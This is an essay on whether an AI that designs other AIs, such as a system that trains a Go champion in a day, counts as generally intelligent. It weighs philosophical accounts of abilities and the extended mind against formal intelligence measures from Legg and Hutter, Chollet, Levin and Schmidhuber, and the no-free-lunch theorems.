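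Chen and colleagues require more than that, namely breadth (abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in them). According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, and in one Turing test people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than anyone asks of an individual person.

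Chen and colleagues contradict Goldfeder and colleagues most directly on the speed of learning. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a year. By that reasoning, the Go designer would be equally intelligent whether it needed a day or a month. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that intelligence consists of that difference in speed.

The two groups disagree less about people than they seem to. Chen concludes only that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too. LeCun could accept this and still deny that people have general intelligence. The comment mentions the view that not even people are generally intelligent, but sets it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, replying on Daily Nous, identified this as the important step. *Turing cycles* (2026), another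 reply to the comment, also says the bigger problem is with the question, not the argument.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection in the same discussion. A table large enough to list a suitable reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argues that good answers are evidence of intelligence in people because the listener knows a human brain produced them, and that we have different evidence about how a computer works. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't show that language models, which can write working programs for tasks nobody has set before, are like the table.

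If Chen and colleagues are right that current language models are generally intelligent, so is an AI designer built on one. Claude, which ran the experiments in Jang's Go project, would qualify because of its range of abilities, even if it had never trained a network. The answer would then be yes for many real AI designers, but for a reason that has little to do with designing AIs.

The argument doesn't extend to the original Go designer, which lacks the required breadth. If its products don't count, it is closer to the calculator than to a person. A company might also make such a designer by training a language model so heavily on AI design that its other abilities decayed. That system would change from generally intelligent to specialized, and nobody could identify exactly when.

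## Whether being able to build an ability counts as having it

Drexler's argument depends on something like the premise that a system can do whatever it can build an AI to do. People who call the Go designer a specialist reject that premise. Philosophers have long studied a similar question about people: whether someone who could learn to do something can, in any sense, already do it.

### Abilities to acquire abilities

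In *De Anima* (translated by J. A. Smith), Aristotle distinguishes three people we might call knowers. The first hasn't studied grammar but, being human, could learn it. The second has learned grammar and can use it at will. The third is using it now, for instance to recognise a letter A. The first two both have a potential they aren't using, but Aristotle thinks these potentials differ, just as a boy and a grown man may each become a general in a different sense. Instruction has to change the first person before he can use grammar, while the second needs no such change. Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he uses his skill.

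The Go designer is like the person who knows grammar when it comes to designing AI, because it can start whenever someone asks. Before it has built anything, it looks more like the person who hasn't studied when it comes to playing Go. But instruction teaches the student grammar, whereas a day of training turns a new network into a Go champion and leaves the designer a beginner. In this respect the designer is closer to the builder, who finishes a house that can keep out the rain but doesn't gain that ability.

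Using grammar is a first-order ability, and being able to learn it is a second-order one. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Origin of the Soul*, defines the mind as a second-order ability, the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities. Knowing English is already a capacity, which people exercise by speaking and reading, so the mind is a "capacity for capacities". Babies therefore have minds, although they can't yet talk or do sums. If intelligence is like this, playing badly doesn't count against the designer's intelligence, just as being unable to talk doesn't count against a baby's.

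However, Kenny's definition is about acquiring abilities, whereas the designer produces them in something else. People do both, since children acquire languages and teachers pass on languages they usually already know. The designer is odd because it can produce skill at Go without having or acquiring that skill itself.

Kenny also gives a reason not to treat being able to build an ability as having it. He separates a capacity from its vehicle, which is whatever gives a thing that capacity. The vehicle of whisky's capacity to intoxicate, for example, is its alcohol. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine a capacity as an object that can pass from one owner to another, as in the Andersen fairy tale where a witch takes an old wife's gift of the gab and gives it to a water-butt. The vehicle of the Go program's skill is its trained network. If someone deleted the designer, the program would play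 as well as before, so the skill is the program's. If someone copied the trained network into the designer, the designer would have a vehicle of its own, and calling it a strong player would no longer involve Kenny's mistake.

Kenny denies that computers have minds, because he thinks the symbols they work with mean something only to us. The difference between acquiring an ability and producing one holds whether or not he is right about that.

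### What it takes to be able to do something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses a tennis player to distinguish two senses of "can". A trained player on a court with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve. Away from the court and without a racquet, the same player still has the general ability. ("General" here does not mean broad.) Before it builds a Go program, the designer has neither kind of ability to play Go at champion level, because it lacks the skill and not just the opportunity. The Go program would supply that skill, so it is not like the racquet, which only lets the player use a skill they already have.

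On one simple theory, an agent has an ability if it would succeed if it tried. If passing on its program's moves counts as success, the designer would succeed at Go given a day but not given a minute. The theory also has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt, since the golfer presumably had the ability to sink it. On the philosopher Romy Jaster's version, which the encyclopedia also describes, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to.

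Suppose that in 95 of every 100 relevant situations somebody wants a Go move within a minute, and in the other 5 they can wait a day. The designer starts with a success rate of 5%. Once it has built and kept a Go program, the rate is close to 100%. If everyone could wait a day, the rate would have been close to 100% from the start. So under Jaster's theory, a designer that hasn't yet built the program can play Go for a customer who plans ahead but not for an opponent sitting at the board, and both answers seem right.

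If we count what people could do in any imaginable situation, almost everyone can do almost everything. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) distinguishes the capacities someone has from those he might have had. Jimmy Carter might have been able to bear children if surgeons had given him a womb, but he doesn't actually have that capacity. An AI that designs other AIs is better placed than Carter because it needs no one else to give it skill at Go, but that is still a skill it might come to have.

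A more generous theory in the encyclopedia comes from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. They hold that you can do something if some action is practically available to you and you would do the thing if you tried that action. Designing a Go program looks like such an action. But it qualifies only if the designer is itself playing Go when it passes on the program's moves, and people disagree about whether it is.

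### Learning and competence

Drexler points out that we use "intelligent" in two ways. We call a child intelligent for their capacity to learn, even if they know very little, and an expert intelligent for their competence. He imagines an expert in science or engineering who can no longer form long-term memories. If this person still solved hard problems brilliantly, we would consider them intelligent.

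Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A system can stay unchanged after release, as the museum's label reader does. Rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, and the trained system then performs without them. Developers can also download knowledge to a second system, with no teaching or study. Drexler thinks it is subtly anthropomorphic to assume that intelligence must include both learning and competence.

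If a child can be intelligent while knowing little, the Go designer can be intelligent while playing Go badly. The learning and the playing also need not happen in the same piece of software. François Chollet's formal account of intelligence similarly separates a system from the skill programs it generates.

But the distinction also counts against the designer. We give a child credit in advance largely because learning changes the child. The designer's own network may be frozen, in which case it resembles the expert who can't form memories: it is very good at designing AI but learns nothing from the requests it handles. Crediting it with the capacity to learn would then mean counting changes in the AIs it builds as its own learning.

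### Whether a product can be part of its designer

If the Go program were part of the designer, its skill would be the designer's too. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), give the best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the head. (This is the same David Chalmers who wrote *The Singularity*.)

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time needed to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the screen does. We would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and they argue that being outside the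 skull is not a good enough reason to treat it differently.

In Clark and Chalmers's main example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

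Clark and Chalmers don't think every notebook qualifies. They list four features of Otto's notebook but regard the last as arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. The table applies the four features to a Go program that the designer keeps and to the museum's label reader, assuming the designer hands over the reader without keeping a copy.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Go program the designer keeps | Label reader the museum takes away |
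|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Yes | Yes, if the designer sends it every Go position | No |
| It is easily available | Yes, he carries it everywhere | Yes, it answers in a moment | No |
| Its owner accepts what it provides automatically | Yes | Yes, and a beginner could hardly check the moves | No, the designer never sees the results |
| Its owner consciously accepted the contents in the past | Yes, he wrote each entry | Partly, because the designer tested the program but never saw these moves | Partly, because the designer tested it before delivery |

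The Go program does well. Unlike a notebook, it works out its answers instead of storing them, but that may not matter. The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that one part of Clark and Chalmers's argument covers processing systems, such as a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. If the argument succeeds and the designer keeps and uses the Go program in the same way, we can't dismiss the program as a mere workaround for bad play.

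The label reader fails the first three tests. If the museum uses it every day, it is more plausibly part of the museum than part of the designer. The designer's ability to build another one is still only the second-order ability.

None of the four features requires Otto to have made the notebook. He could have bought it with the addresses already printed, which would at most affect the fourth. An AI that downloaded KataGo and consulted it for every move would likewise have the same claim to Go skill as a designer that had spent a day building a Go program. The argument also doesn't show that the designer can play Go before it has built the program, just as Otto doesn't believe an address merely because he could find it out and write it down. On Clark and Chalmers's argument, a system has the abilities it can reliably call on, and being able to build an ability isn't enough.

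Clark and Chalmers might also count more as part of a person's mind than most people would accept. They allow that a spouse, a secretary or a favourite waiter could hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person trusts and relies on them enough. People may be more willing to accept this about beliefs than about skills. A hospital manager may rely on a radiologist just as completely, but few of us would say that the manager can read X-rays.

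The main objection is that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa imagine asking Clark why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and Clark answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. They call the inference from being coupled to a mind to being part of it the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. On their view, whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process inside it, not on how closely it is connected.

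This is a good objection to any argument from connection alone. A defender can reply that a part need not think by itself to belong to a system that does, since no single nerve cell knows where the museum is. But that shows only that the Go program could be part of the designer, not that it is.

Adams and Aizawa's own account of what makes a process mental is harder to apply to AI. They place the mind inside the brain partly because brains process information very differently from devices such as DVD players and phones. The designer and its Go program may both be neural networks, so that difference could be small or absent. Adams and Aizawa also require at least some states with a meaning of their own, unlike a stop sign, whose meaning comes from social convention. Kenny denies that computers have minds for much the same reason. If he is right, neither the designer nor the program has a mind,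 so the question of where the designer's mind ends doesn't arise, though we could still ask which system can play Go.

### Whether it matters where an ability came from

Block's paper is best known for a conversation machine that works like Tim Maudlin's table of replies. A judge types messages to it for an hour. Its programmers have already listed every conversation that anyone could type in that time and in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. With 100 sentences in the hour and 10¹⁵ candidates for each, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences to consider, far more than there are particles in the universe. The machine only has to be possible in principle, because Block is attacking a definition of intelligence as the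 capacity to give sensible replies. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

Block denies that everything a product does is really its maker's work. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. The conversation machine is unintelligent because it only looks up answers that people worked out, and Block adds that it would be equally unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. On this view, a system's intelligence depends on how it arrives at its answers, not on who made it.

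By this standard, the skill at Go belongs to the Go program. The program works out its own moves, and the designer, being a beginner, couldn't have thought of most of them. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by repeating each one's moves against the other. His games are no evidence of how good he is at chess. A designer that passes on its program's moves is doing much the same. Unlike Jones, the designer made the player whose moves it passes on. That is strong evidence of skill at making Go programs, but it doesn't make the designer good at Go, just as having a daughter who is good at chess doesn't make her parents good at it.

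The same question applies to the designer's skill at design. Suppose people built a warehouse of AIs in advance, one for every request on a very long list. When a request arrives, a simple program waits a day, so that it seems to be designing something, and then sends out the right AI. A customer whose request was on the list couldn't tell this program from the Go designer. But the program has no skill at design, for the same reason that Block's machine has no wit. Before we credit an AI with even the second-order ability, we need to know that it did the design work itself.

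Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against Block that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Someone who applied this argument to the warehouse would look for a request it can't meet, such as a game invented after the warehouse was finished. This test is useful for real AIs that design other AIs, because their makers may have prepared them for the usual benchmarks, and it doesn't require understanding how they work inside.

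### Delay, cost, help and keeping the product

The premise that a system can do whatever it can build an AI to do is too strong, but it is nearly true under some conditions. One is that building the AI takes little time compared with the task. A lawyer who says she can handle a shipping case may mean that she can after a week's reading, and nobody thinks she is lying if the case will last a year. Similarly, a designer can reasonably be said to be able to run a warehouse for a year if it needs a day to prepare. But a day is too long if it has thirty seconds to make a Go move.

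Cost works similarly. Suppose each product takes $5,000 of computing to build. That is half a cent a move over a million Go moves, but far too much to pay for a single move. Cost also separates being able to do any one task from being able to do all of them. Preparing for ten thousand tasks would cost $50 million. A designer with only $5,000 could take on any one of them but would then have to turn down the rest, whereas a person who can cook, drive and speak French keeps all three skills whichever one they use.

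Help from people counts against the designer when it supplies the skill in question. Paying the electricity bill supplies none of that skill, but a person who notices that training has gone wrong and explains how to fix it supplies a good deal, so the ability to build a Go champion belongs partly to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. A designer that needs an expert nearby can build Go champions only in the wide sense.

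Keeping the trained network probably matters most, because then only the first opponent has to wait. But the designer may still be unable to tell a pupil why a move is good, since it receives only the move. If it attached the network to itself as a module, and its own reasoning could draw on the module's judgment of a position, it could explain its moves, compare games and teach. Clark and Chalmers say that once a module is plugged into a brain, what it does is as much a part of thought as if it had always been there. Few people would still say that this designer plays Go like a beginner.

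## What formal measures of intelligence say

Whether the Go designer can play Go depends partly on how long people will wait for a move and on who supplied the skill. The two best-known formal measures of intelligence treat these factors very differently. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure counts a delay only if it reduces reward. François Chollet's measure leaves time out but takes into account whatever the developers built in.

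### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this definition as a formula. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward for a correct guess is a dollar. With fair coins, the player should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess.

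The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect to collect in μ, so it is between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

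The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

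Specialized systems score badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that brought the most reward.

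Scoring the Go designer requires deciding which actions are its own. Legg and Hutter set no conditions on what happens inside an agent, so even an enormous look-up table, like the one in Block's conversation machine, would score highly if it succeeded in enough environments. The designer therefore earns the reward if it passes on its Go program's moves as its own actions, but the program earns it if the designer hands the program to a customer. There are also environments in which the action is to submit a finished program and the reward depends on how well that program plays. The designer would do superbly in those, even though it wouldn't play Go itself.

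The formula counts time only in turns, so a designer that spends a day training a network between two turns loses no reward if the environment waits. Legg and Hutter think that adding limits on computing resources to a definition of intelligence is "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are a fact of life, they already apply to every agent. And if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

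Time spent building another AI matters if the agent could have earned reward during those turns. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at turn 640, and after 1,000 turns it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight near-term reward gets. Legg and Hutter don't choose a single weighting. They cap the total reward instead, so the timing of rewards can differ between environments.

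Some environments spread reward evenly over a long period. If one gave the same reward every day for 100 days, a designer that received nothing on the first day would miss only 1% of the available reward. Others give almost all their reward at the start. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go up or down, and on turn k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if it moves in the opposite direction from the turn before. An agent that spends the first ten turns preparing can receive at most about 0.001 from all later turns.

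This alternation game affects the designer's score far more than Go does. If the shortest description of Go took 1,000 bits, Go's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. A designer that could produce a champion at any board game but took dozens of turns on every trivial puzzle might score below the learner with the table. That seems a strange way to judge a system whose value lies entirely in hard tasks.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a one-symbol command for Go, Go would have one of the largest weights. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to make little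 difference for highly intelligent agents, but acknowledge that it can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### Efficiency in gaining skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. Chollet proposes instead to measure how efficiently a system gains new skills.

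His account has two parts, an intelligent system and the skill programs it generates. At each step of training, the system generates a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to update itself. The last skill program then responds to new situations without the intelligent system's involvement, and its skill is its average score.

One of Chollet's examples of an intelligent system is "a neural network generation and training algorithm for games". The skill program it produces is the finished network for one game. This closely resembles the Go designer and its Go program. On this account, the designer's bad play doesn't count against its intelligence, because skill is a property of the program, while intelligence is a property of the process that produced it. Chollet thinks AI researchers have long confused the two. People can play chess well only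 by using a general ability to learn, so we are right to consider a strong human player intelligent. But a chess program's strength may come entirely from the intelligence of its programmers.

Chollet uses skill programs to measure any learner, including a person, by imagining a frozen copy of what the learner can do at a given moment. His formula therefore treats a system that learns Go the same way as a system that builds a separate Go program. It measures how good the system is at producing skill, regardless of whether the skill belongs to the system or to the program it builds, so it doesn't quite amount to an endorsement of Drexler's view.

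The formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that someone places on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training. The sum covers the curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that succeeds only half the time loses half the credit. The other three terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E).

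Chollet defines these three with the same idea of complexity that Legg and Hutter use. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with X supplied for free. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, D the system before training, and R the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. Then:

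P = (H(S) − H(S | D)) / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, D) / H(S)

P is the fraction of the solution that the system contained at the start. GD is the fraction still missing given both the original system and the best possible summary of the training. E adds up how much each new piece of training data reduced what remained to be found, again as a fraction of H(S).

A small example illustrates generalisation difficulty. Suppose a system has to label points on a line as true or false, and learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is true, that rule fails. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fit the first two points failed on the third. If that rule had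 worked, generalisation difficulty would be zero and solving the task would earn no credit.

#### What the developers' work costs the designer

By Chollet's measure, two AI designers that produce equally good programs for the same game can differ greatly in intelligence. In an invented example where ω and θ are both 1, the first designer has priors of 0.3, meaning it starts with 30% of the solution. It gets 0.9 from experience and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 0.5. The second designer's developers have hidden a strong program for the game inside it, so its priors are 0.95, its experience is 0.05 and its generalisation difficulty is only 0.02. It scores 0.02 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.02, which makes the first designer 25 times as intelligent by this measure.

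The second designer gets little credit because the developers did the work. Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, which he calls testing developer-aware generalisation. Hernández-Orallo (2016) makes the same complaint in *AI Evaluation*, saying that tests of specialised AI systems often evaluate the researchers who designed the systems. On this view, Deep Blue's team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

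Chollet wants to penalise a system for only some of what it starts with. He separates knowledge about the world from knowledge about how to learn, and counts the latter as part of intelligence. So an AI designer's skill at choosing networks and spotting failed training runs should count in its favour, while a built-in library of Go openings should not. Chollet admits that the boundary is partly subjective, and his formula doesn't make the distinction, because P includes anything in the starting system that shortens the solution.

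A designer based on a language model would have large priors for Go, since its training text probably included descriptions of AlphaZero and the code of several Go programs. It would therefore get much less credit for building another champion Go program than for building a champion at a game invented last week. The new game would also be a better test of whether the designer can handle any task.

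Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. He mentions that efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk could be added. Without these, a designer that needs a month gets the same score as one that needs a day, if both start with the same knowledge and learn from the same data. Goldfeder and colleagues would rank the faster one higher.

Taken literally, the formula implies that Go is almost solved before training begins, because it leaves out computation. The shortest program that plays at champion level is probably a few lines of code that follow every possible game to its end, and anyone who has the rules already has most of that program. But it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. The hard part is finding a program that plays well and chooses its moves in a reasonable time.

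*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficiency in gaining skills captures the whole everyday idea of intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and he says that general intelligence is a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks. His measure could therefore give the Go designer a score for a chosen set of tasks, but it couldn't answer the original question with a plain yes.

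### Trying every program

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure, now usually called universal search, that can find programs that solve a huge range of problems without knowing anything about the problems. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the procedure runs all possible programs side by side, checks every answer they produce, and stops at the first correct one. A program l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, so shorter programs get more.

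An even simpler version numbers the programs and divides the computer's steps among them. The first program runs on every second step, the second on every second step that remains, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program eventually gets a turn, even if another never stops.

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers. It suits a problem such as finding two numbers whose product is a given large number, because multiplying them is easy. If some program of length l solves the problem, the total time is at most:

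2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

If the shortest good solver is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and takes one second to run and check, universal search could take 2¹⁰⁰ seconds. That is about 4 × 10²² years, nearly three trillion times the age of the universe.

So a trivial procedure can be general in principle. Universal search would find a solver for every problem that has one and whose solutions can be checked quickly. Similarly, the crude program that meets Hassabis's definition would eventually find a superb Go program, but the Go designer is impressive because it does so in only a day.

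The same calculation shows how much the designer has to know already. If it knew 80 of the 100 bits, it would have 2²⁰ possibilities left, and trying each for a second would take about 12 days. To finish within a day, it could leave at most 16 bits to trial and error, since trying 2¹⁶ possibilities would take about 18 hours. It would have to get the other 84 bits from what it knows about the task, programming or similar problems. A real designer can also learn from its failures, but it needs some knowledge to interpret them.

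Hutter notes that researchers have successfully applied Levin's method to some hard machine-learning problems by using it carefully. The formula implies that this is possible only if the solver is very short in the chosen programming language. A language that makes the right solver short already contains a good deal of human insight into the problem.

### Searching for proofs

Hutter's algorithm removes the enormous multiplier for well-defined problems by searching for proofs as well as programs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes these as problems where people can formally prove that a solution is correct and quickly compute a proven limit on how long it takes.

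The algorithm does three things at once. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10% working out those limits for the particular case in hand. It uses the remaining 80% to run whichever program currently has the best limit. For a case x, and any program p that provably solves the problem within a time t(x), the total time is at most:

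5 × t(x) + d × (the time to compute t(x)) + c

The constants d and c depend on the program but not on the case. For large enough cases, the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the best program that anyone could prove correct, provided that program's time limit is easy to compute. For example, it would benefit from a faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers even if no mathematician had discovered it yet.

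However, c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as much information as two lines of text, c is more than 10³⁰² steps. The algorithm can remember its progress and take these steps only once for each problem, much as only the first customer in Drexler's scheme has to wait for a new service, but 10³⁰² steps are too many to finish even once.

The need for proof also excludes most of what an AI designer would be used for. Nobody has a formal definition of a correct reading of an X-ray, and Hutter says his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. The best move in Go does have an exact definition, but if the algorithm had to find perfect moves, it would ignore a network like AlphaZero's, because there is no proof that the network's moves are the best ones.

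In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) objects that the methods of Levin and Hutter can never improve their own search procedures, so they cannot escape slowdowns that he says are typically far greater than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function.

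The machine changes its code only after proving that the change would bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving it alone includes the option of finding a better change later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine can also improve how it searches for improvements.

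Some changes are easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber imagines a machine controlling a robot whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The machine has no time to prove which route is best, but it could quickly prove that setting out now is better than going hungry. Many other changes can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements that it can't prove, and a machine with limited time will also miss proofs that take too long to find. In either case, the machine has to ignore an improvement that might have been valuable.

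Engineers seldom have the proofs that a Gödel machine needs. The improvements in Jang's Go project came from running experiments, and it is hard to see how anyone could have proved beforehand that they would work. For the same reason, current systems named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving them useful.

The Gödel machine wouldn't necessarily become more general either. Schmidhuber points out that if repeating one simple action forever earned the most reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Although it could redesign itself in almost any way, it would then have made itself as narrow as possible, because its goal required nothing else.

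Hein and Condat's *Can Machines Design?* (2018) adapts the idea to a machine that designs other things, such as software or spacecraft. One part of their "design Gödel machine" combines components into new designs according to a set of rules. Another part looks for proofs that changing the rules, or how they are used, would lead to better designs. This comes close to a formal description of a full R&D designer, but it is only a framework, and the paper leaves a working example for future research. The machine would also need proofs, so it would have the same difficulty as Schmidhuber's.

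### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes argue that no AI designer could be good at every task because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which are about all possible problems. David Wolpert, who helped prove the original theorems in the 1990s, explains two versions of them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

The version for search concerns finding good candidates in a finite set. A problem is a function that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm tests candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and can use the scores so far to choose the next. Performance can be any measure that depends only on the scores found after a given number of tests. According to the theorem, any two search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible functions, if every function counts equally.

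The version for learning concerns predictions. A learning algorithm receives data d, which gives the value of an unknown function f at some points, and has to predict its value elsewhere. The theorem counts errors only at points outside the data and holds for certain common ways of scoring them. If every function is equally likely, any two algorithms A and B have the same expected error:

E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

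To see why, suppose a product has three possible designs, each of which either works or fails. There are eight possible patterns of success and failure, all equally likely. A designer with time for two tests will find a working design in six of the eight, whichever two designs it tests and however it uses the first result to choose the second. Because the patterns are equally likely, the designer learns nothing about the other designs from the first result.

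Now suppose that designs 1 and 2 are so similar that they always succeed or fail together, which leaves four patterns. Testing designs 1 and 3 finds a working design in three of those patterns, but testing 1 and 2 does so in only two. The world now has some structure, and a designer that knows about it does better than one that doesn't.

Real problems are highly structured. Similar X-rays usually have similar diagnoses, and a small change to a network usually changes its performance only a little. Hernández-Orallo argues that the theorems' conditions are implausible for real-world problems, because they require a problem and its exact opposite to be equally likely. Legg and Hutter answer an objection based on the theorems by saying that their formula doesn't weight environments equally, and Schmidhuber replies that the theorems cover only a very special case. So the theorems don't rule out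 an AI that designs other AIs and excels at every task people would ever want done.

Wolpert cautions, however, that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use. If designs 1 and 3 were the similar pair, testing 1 and 2 would be the better plan. An algorithm does well on problems whose structure it fits, and it has to do correspondingly worse on others. Human abilities show this too. Chollet reports that people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest computer rules at finding the longest route.

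An AI designer can't escape this by choosing a different method for each task. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of learning algorithms. One tests them all on part of the data and uses the one that predicts best. The other runs the same tests and uses the one that predicts worst. Each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learning algorithm, so the two do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A designer that tries several networks and keeps the best is doing what the first scientist does. It will almost certainly beat the second scientist in practice, but only because methods that have predicted well in the real world tend to keep doing so.

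The theorems do count against reading "any task" literally, because no designer could build products that do better than chance on average over every conceivable problem. For the Go designer, "any task" has to mean something like any task with the sort of structure found in our world, which is also how most people would understand the phrase.

### An invented example with two rankings

This example is invented, and its numbers are much simpler than real ones would be. A firm can buy either a fixed collection of specialised AIs or an AI designer. The collection has a perfect program for grading apples and another for reading gas meters, but it can't learn anything new. The designer starts with no programs and takes a day to build a perfect one for any job. Each job lasts four days and gives a quarter of its reward each day, so the designer misses the first quarter. The weights correspond to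 2^(−K(μ)) in Legg and Hutter's formula.

| Job | Weight | Collection's reward | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading apples | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reading gas meters | 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Spotting forged tickets | 1/8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.75** | **0.66** |

Although the collection cannot handle forged tickets, it scores highest on this measure because its two jobs have the largest weights and it starts work immediately.

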